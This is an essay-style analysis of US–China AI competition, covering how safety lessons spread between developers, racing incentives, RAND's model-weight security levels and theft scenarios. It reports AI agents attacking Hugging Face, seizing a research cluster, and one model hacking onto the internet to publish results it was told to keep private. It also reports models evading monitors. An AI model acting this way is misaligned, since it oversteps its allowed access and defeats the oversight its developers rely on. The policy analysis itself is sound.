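The company that first develops a new AI ability is also the first that can have an accident with it. For example, an internal model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Chinese developers take roughly half a year to catch up, and until they do, nothing Moonshot or DeepSeek does can change the risk from an ability that only American companies have.

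Anthropic's internal models show how much can happen before a release. METR studied the company's research for 11 weeks and found that its most capable models were unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the best of these models estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come partly from informal polls and may well be too high. But if AI that can improve itself escapes human control, it will probably happen first inside a company like this one.

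A developer with a lead of a few months may avoid an accident, but a careless follower could still have the same accident once its models catch up, unless it has learned from the leader how to prevent it. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-weight ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

### Copying safety, and what it costs

Rivals can copy some safety work for free. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic began its own search for incidents on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. It then urged other developers to do the same. In September OpenAI published six reports on unexpected behaviour by its models under a new policy. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes that policy and lists other AI developers among those the disclosures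 are meant to inform. Chinese developers can read these reports too, but Anthropic's quick reaction is weak evidence of how a company under another government would respond.

Some of the lessons are specific enough to use. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. OpenAI also tested its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on the records of the incident. It concluded that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran these tests itself, when it already knew what to look for. Still, it had most of these tools before July and had not switched them on.

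Precautions like these slow a developer down very little. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if the instructions had clearly explained which systems were part of the exercise. That explanation would have taken a sentence or two. An agent that reports that it is stuck can also save money by wasting less computing power. The agents in the Hugging Face attack used a great deal of it trying to defeat a check that did not exist, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

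Making a new generation of models trustworthy costs much more. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the share of OpenAI's computing power spent on alignment had "substantially increased", to a low double-digit percentage. OpenAI also says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search its old records for misbehaviour, using around 7,000 dedicated chips. Some of that spending is needed only because OpenAI did not look earlier. But a company that gives a tenth or more of its computing power to alignment has less for other work, which puts it at a disadvantage unless alignment also makes its models more useful.

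A developer's safeguards also have to keep up with its models. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet, but added that it was better than earlier models at working around restrictions. OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but was better at evading the monitors in some of them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes these results from OpenAI's documentation and takes them as a sign that the company is losing ground. If he is right, a developer has to improve its safeguards every few months just to keep its risk at the same level, and halving the risk would take more.

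### What a developer cannot reduce alone

None of this protects anyone from a criminal who downloads a Chinese open-weight model. Kwon described the Australian breach as an accident and said that others might do such things intentionally. In the example above, such misuse would be part of the rival's 10 per cent.

The example also assumes that the two developers' risks are independent, and they may not be. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside company, and that breaches at three laboratories involved the same supplier. Developers also train their models in similar ways, and a Chinese model trained on Claude's answers might pick up some of Claude's faults.

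Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the same hidden flaw causes a disaster at both the Western and the Chinese developer, and otherwise it causes one at neither. The total risk is then 10 per cent, rather than the 19 per cent it would be if the two risks were independent. If only the Western developer adopts a repair that halves its own risk, the total stays at 10 per cent because the Chinese system still has the flaw. If both adopt the repair, the total falls to 5 per cent. Shared causes therefore weaken the case for acting alone, but they make it much more valuable to publish whatever works.

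### Should a careful developer stay at the front?

A company can check an internet connection without falling behind its rivals, whatever its position among them. Restraint that slows a developer down is harder, because a developer that falls far behind may lose its customers and its best researchers, and governments and competitors may stop listening to it. Anthropic makes a similar argument against pausing alone in its policy. On this view, a careful developer should stay close enough to the leading developers to study the most dangerous systems and to build them before someone less careful does.

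There is some evidence that a leading position is useful. METR could describe how AI is speeding up research inside a leading company because Anthropic invited it in. Thezvi, who was at first sceptical of Anthropic's regular risk reports, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company includes a lot of information "that it did not have to disclose". OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge to admit outside evaluators and has since signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, though the White House accord also committed it to independent assessments. Amodei's call for a slowdown won support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company. If he had run a company in tenth place, people could have dismissed the call as an attempt to catch up.

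The objection is that another fast company speeds up the race, however good its intentions. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as quickly since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself. Amodei published his call for a slowdown while METR was still doing this research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's decision to remove many details from the published report, because they risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Withholding those details may keep the roadmap from competitors, but they can still see the finished models and try to match or distil them.

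Another invented example shows how the two effects compare. Suppose only the first company to build a very powerful system can cause a disaster, with a chance of 5 per cent if it is careful and 10 per cent if it is careless. If the careful company drops out, the risk is 10 per cent. If it stays in and wins half the time, the overall risk falls to 7.5 per cent. But if the extra competition makes the careless company even less careful, raising its own risk to 15 per cent, the overall risk is 10 per cent, the same as if the careful company had dropped out.

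Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. If Anthropic left the race, others could still chase and copy OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic probably adds only modestly to the race's speed. That is a reasonable defence of staying, but every leading company can use it, and each is likely to think of itself as the careful one. The incidents of 2026 are a reason to have outsiders judge how careful each company is.

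The case for staying at the front also assumes that the company will slow down when the danger becomes serious enough. Anthropic did so briefly in the summer, but it is less clear whether it would recognise when a longer stop was needed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

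## Does protecting model weights keep Western developers ahead?

Protecting model weights helps a leading developer stay ahead because rivals who can't steal a finished model have to train their own. Security costs money and slows researchers down, so it counts as restraint, but competition from China strengthens the case for it. A Western company that neglects security to move faster may have its models stolen by the rivals it is trying to outpace. But guarding the weights does not stop a competitor from copying a model's answers or hiring the people who built it, and Anthropic, for one, does not claim that it could keep out the best state hackers.

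### What would a thief gain?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists. The report focuses on weights because they are the product of everything a developer has spent on chips, data and research. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would pay only to run the model, which RAND estimates at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. These prices are old, but a thief would still save the whole cost of training.

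A thief could also remove the model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage AI companies to be careful.

Weights are easier to guard than ideas. An engineer can remember how a model is designed, but the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and few employees need to read the whole file. A company can therefore limit how fast data leaves its servers. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would need more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the company much longer to notice.

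### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Access only through software that resists copying; two independent layers of security |
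| SL4 | The standard operations of leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND lists 38 ways to obtain model weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Strong protection against one does not make up for a gap elsewhere, so a company that guards its main servers perfectly could still lose the weights through a forgotten second copy. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centres.

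In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. A developer can store weights on a network with no outside connection, but its customers need to reach the model over the internet. The most capable states also have large stocks of zero-days, software flaws unknown to the maker. RAND thought developers would probably need devices that did not yet exist and help from national security agencies. Work on the details has since begun, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites US government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, including shielding against the radio signals that computers give off.

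RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest security levels but not the highest. Some thought security level 3 (SL3) measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also said the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or impractical.

### What have developers promised, and who has checked?

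According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public promise about security. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that could do the work of its AI research teams, but wants the whole field to adopt that level.

Anthropic activated stronger protections, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not yet established whether the model needed them. It described the standard as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers", which makes it closest to RAND's SL3. According to Anthropic's report, the measures include limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. Anthropic did not promise to stop Chinese state hackers, the thieves most relevant to the argument about China.

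Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to maintain or improve these protections, but it treats SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry because, as Williams and Freund explain, it fears falling behind companies that do not meet that standard. This is a stronger argument against pausing alone than against tightening security alone, because a pause gives competitors time, while security keeps a finished model from them. But if SL4 slowed Anthropic's researchers a great deal, the company could still lose ground to an American rival that had weaker security but avoided theft.

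Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of completing a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. Anthropic also set out to build a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, to find out how much productivity it would lose. In May 2026, it postponed part of that project to concentrate on the more ordinary improvements, and doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October, it had finished the prototype, though without giving much attention to physical security, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It published no figure for the lost productivity.

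The timetable is tight by Anthropic's own estimates. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, several months before the July deadline. It expects to have met most of its safety goals by the time such AI arrives, but these goals are not firm commitments.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The speaker in *Security* said she could only estimate developers' security levels because none of the actual levels were public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for a third-party review about once a year, but the reviewer concentrates on whether the company followed its procedures, not on how well they work. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed description of the defences would help attackers. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host could help if the companies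 let them inspect security as well as models.

### What changed after the summer of 2026?

The incidents of 2026 showed that AI agents are among the insiders a developer has to guard against. OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's research clusters during the attack on Hugging Face. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that hacked its way onto the internet and published its benchmark results on GitHub, though OpenAI had told it to keep them private. A few test scores are much easier to smuggle out than terabytes of weights, but the model did get past controls that should have kept it offline. Transformer also warns that a malicious employee could get an AI to hand its own weights to a foreign government, though nobody has reported such a case.

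After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI placed strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", according to a statement quoted in Conger's *Autonomous Threat*. It later added barriers between its research systems and the internet, mainly to contain its own agents. These should also make theft harder, since an intruder has to get data out through the same connections, but barriers that stop an agent from breaking out by accident may not stop a patient foreign spy.

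In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the computers in them. It said the reason was its growing number of data centres, and didn't cite the summer's incidents. It also wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and other AI systems.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

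The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Neither incident is evidence that a Chinese competitor broke in and took a frontier model.

This silence proves little, because spies try not to be noticed. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most of the attacks by highly resourced states they knew of had never become public. But a secret theft is only a possibility, and anyone who claims that China has stolen a frontier model's weights needs direct evidence, such as a statement from the company concerned or an indictment.

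The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, concerned trade secrets, though people sometimes cite it in place of such evidence. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about Google's AI chips, its networking equipment, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During the year or so that he was uploading files to a personal account, he visited a Chinese start-up that had offered him a senior job. He later founded his own company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which he wrote of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

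In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts each of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The case shows that an insider could take valuable AI secrets from a well-defended company for months, but not that the Chinese state directed Ding or that he obtained a model.

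A more recent incident at Anthropic exposed a model but not its weights. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, workers at a data-labelling contractor exploited a flaw in April 2026 to get a key to Mythos Preview, a model not available to the public. They could use it for about two weeks, until Anthropic learned of their access from an outside report and ended it within 90 minutes. Anthropic could cut them off because the model was still on servers it controlled, but it could not have recalled stolen weights.

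### A six-month lead, with and without theft

Suppose a US company finishes training model A on 1 January. A Chinese company is six months behind, and each company needs six months to develop its next model, B. The table shows what happens if the Chinese company steals A on the day training ends.

| Event | Without theft | With theft |
|---|---|---|
| US company has A | 1 January | 1 January |
| Chinese company has A | 1 July | 1 January |
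| US company finishes B | 1 July | 1 July |
| Chinese company finishes B | The following 1 January | Between 1 July and the following 1 January |

The theft wipes out the lead in A. Its effect on the lead in B depends on what the Chinese company can do with A. If it can build on A as well as the US company can, for instance by using it to automate research, the two companies stay level. If it can only run A, its own research continues on the old schedule, and the US company is six months ahead again when it finishes B. A company with fewer chips and no access to the training methods would probably fall somewhere in between, unless it kept stealing new models.

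*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That estimate seems too high for a theft by China today, because the US lead is only about half a year. It might become realistic if AI begins to accelerate its own development and the lead grows.

#### When is security worth the delay?

Security strengthens a lead only if the developer loses less time to precautions than it would expect to lose to theft. For example, suppose strong security delays the US company by one month and a theft would eliminate its whole lead. The percentages below are invented.

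| Lead before security | Chance of theft, without and with security | Expected lead without security | Expected lead with security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% and 10% | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 6 months | 10% and 0% | 5.4 months | 5 months |
| 2 months | 50% and 10% | 1 month | 0.9 months |

In the first row, security is clearly worthwhile. In the second, theft is so unlikely that the precautions use up more of the lead than they save. With a six-month lead and perfect protection, the month's delay is worthwhile only if the chance of theft is above about 17 per cent. The last row shows why security helps a developer with a substantial lead more than one barely ahead of its rivals, which has less to protect. The calculation leaves out the benefit of keeping a dangerous model away from criminals, which might justify the delay on its own.

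Anyone who thinks China is determined to win and has capable spies should therefore want stricter security, even if it slows development somewhat. A US official who says every month counts has good reason to help pay for that security.

### What does weight security leave open?

Securing model weights does not prevent distillation. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

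Ideas are even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes how someone can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation or pick it up from a glimpse of a screen. Employees also take what they know to their next job. The report proposes five security levels for ideas too, but a company that hid every useful technique from most of its researchers would struggle to make progress. Ding's files were largely this kind of know-how.

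Weight security also does nothing for models when the developer publishes the weights. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need such models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. An American company that releases its best weights gives every competitor access to them, however much it previously spent on security.

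These gaps limit how much of a lead security can preserve, but security still helps. A competitor that steals the weights gets the original model, while one that distils it has to train its own and usually ends up with a weaker model.

### Can a company safely hold back a finished model?

A delayed release preserves a developer's lead only if nobody steals the model in the meantime. If the US company in the example finished training A by 1 January but spent six weeks improving its safeguards before release, a thief could be using an unprotected copy before the first customer had access. Defenders would lose the head start the delay should have given them.

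Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic announced a delay of this kind on 30 November 2026. The company wanted stronger safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and Amodei said it might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. A longer wait leaves more time for someone to steal the weights. If the chance of theft were 2 per cent a week, it would be about 11 per cent over six weeks and 41 per cent over six months.

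The risk of theft is a reason to have strong security in place before training ends, especially for a company that plans long delays or wants to keep its most powerful models for internal use. Releasing a model early would not remove the risk, because the weights of a leading model stay valuable after customers can use it.

### Do Chinese developers need to protect their weights?

A Chinese company that publishes its best model has little reason to guard that model afterwards. But the company may need to protect the model before release, and several companies now hold something back. Moonshot, for instance, has a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with stronger hacking abilities than the one it announced, and theft of that version would defeat the company's main precaution. The Chinese AI Safety Commitments include no specific promise to prevent such theft.

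Chinese developers also have reasons to protect their model weights. They compete with one another, and foreign intelligence agencies have an obvious interest in them. The proposed Chinese export controls would give companies another reason to track who has copies of their largest models. These reasons will become stronger as Chinese models improve and more of them stay closed.

RAND notes that a company finds it much harder to protect its weights in a country whose intelligence services operate at home. A Chinese developer would struggle to keep a model from its own government, however good its defences against foreigners and criminals. But it could still make criminals less likely to obtain a dangerous model before anyone has prepared for it, which would benefit people in the West as well as in China.
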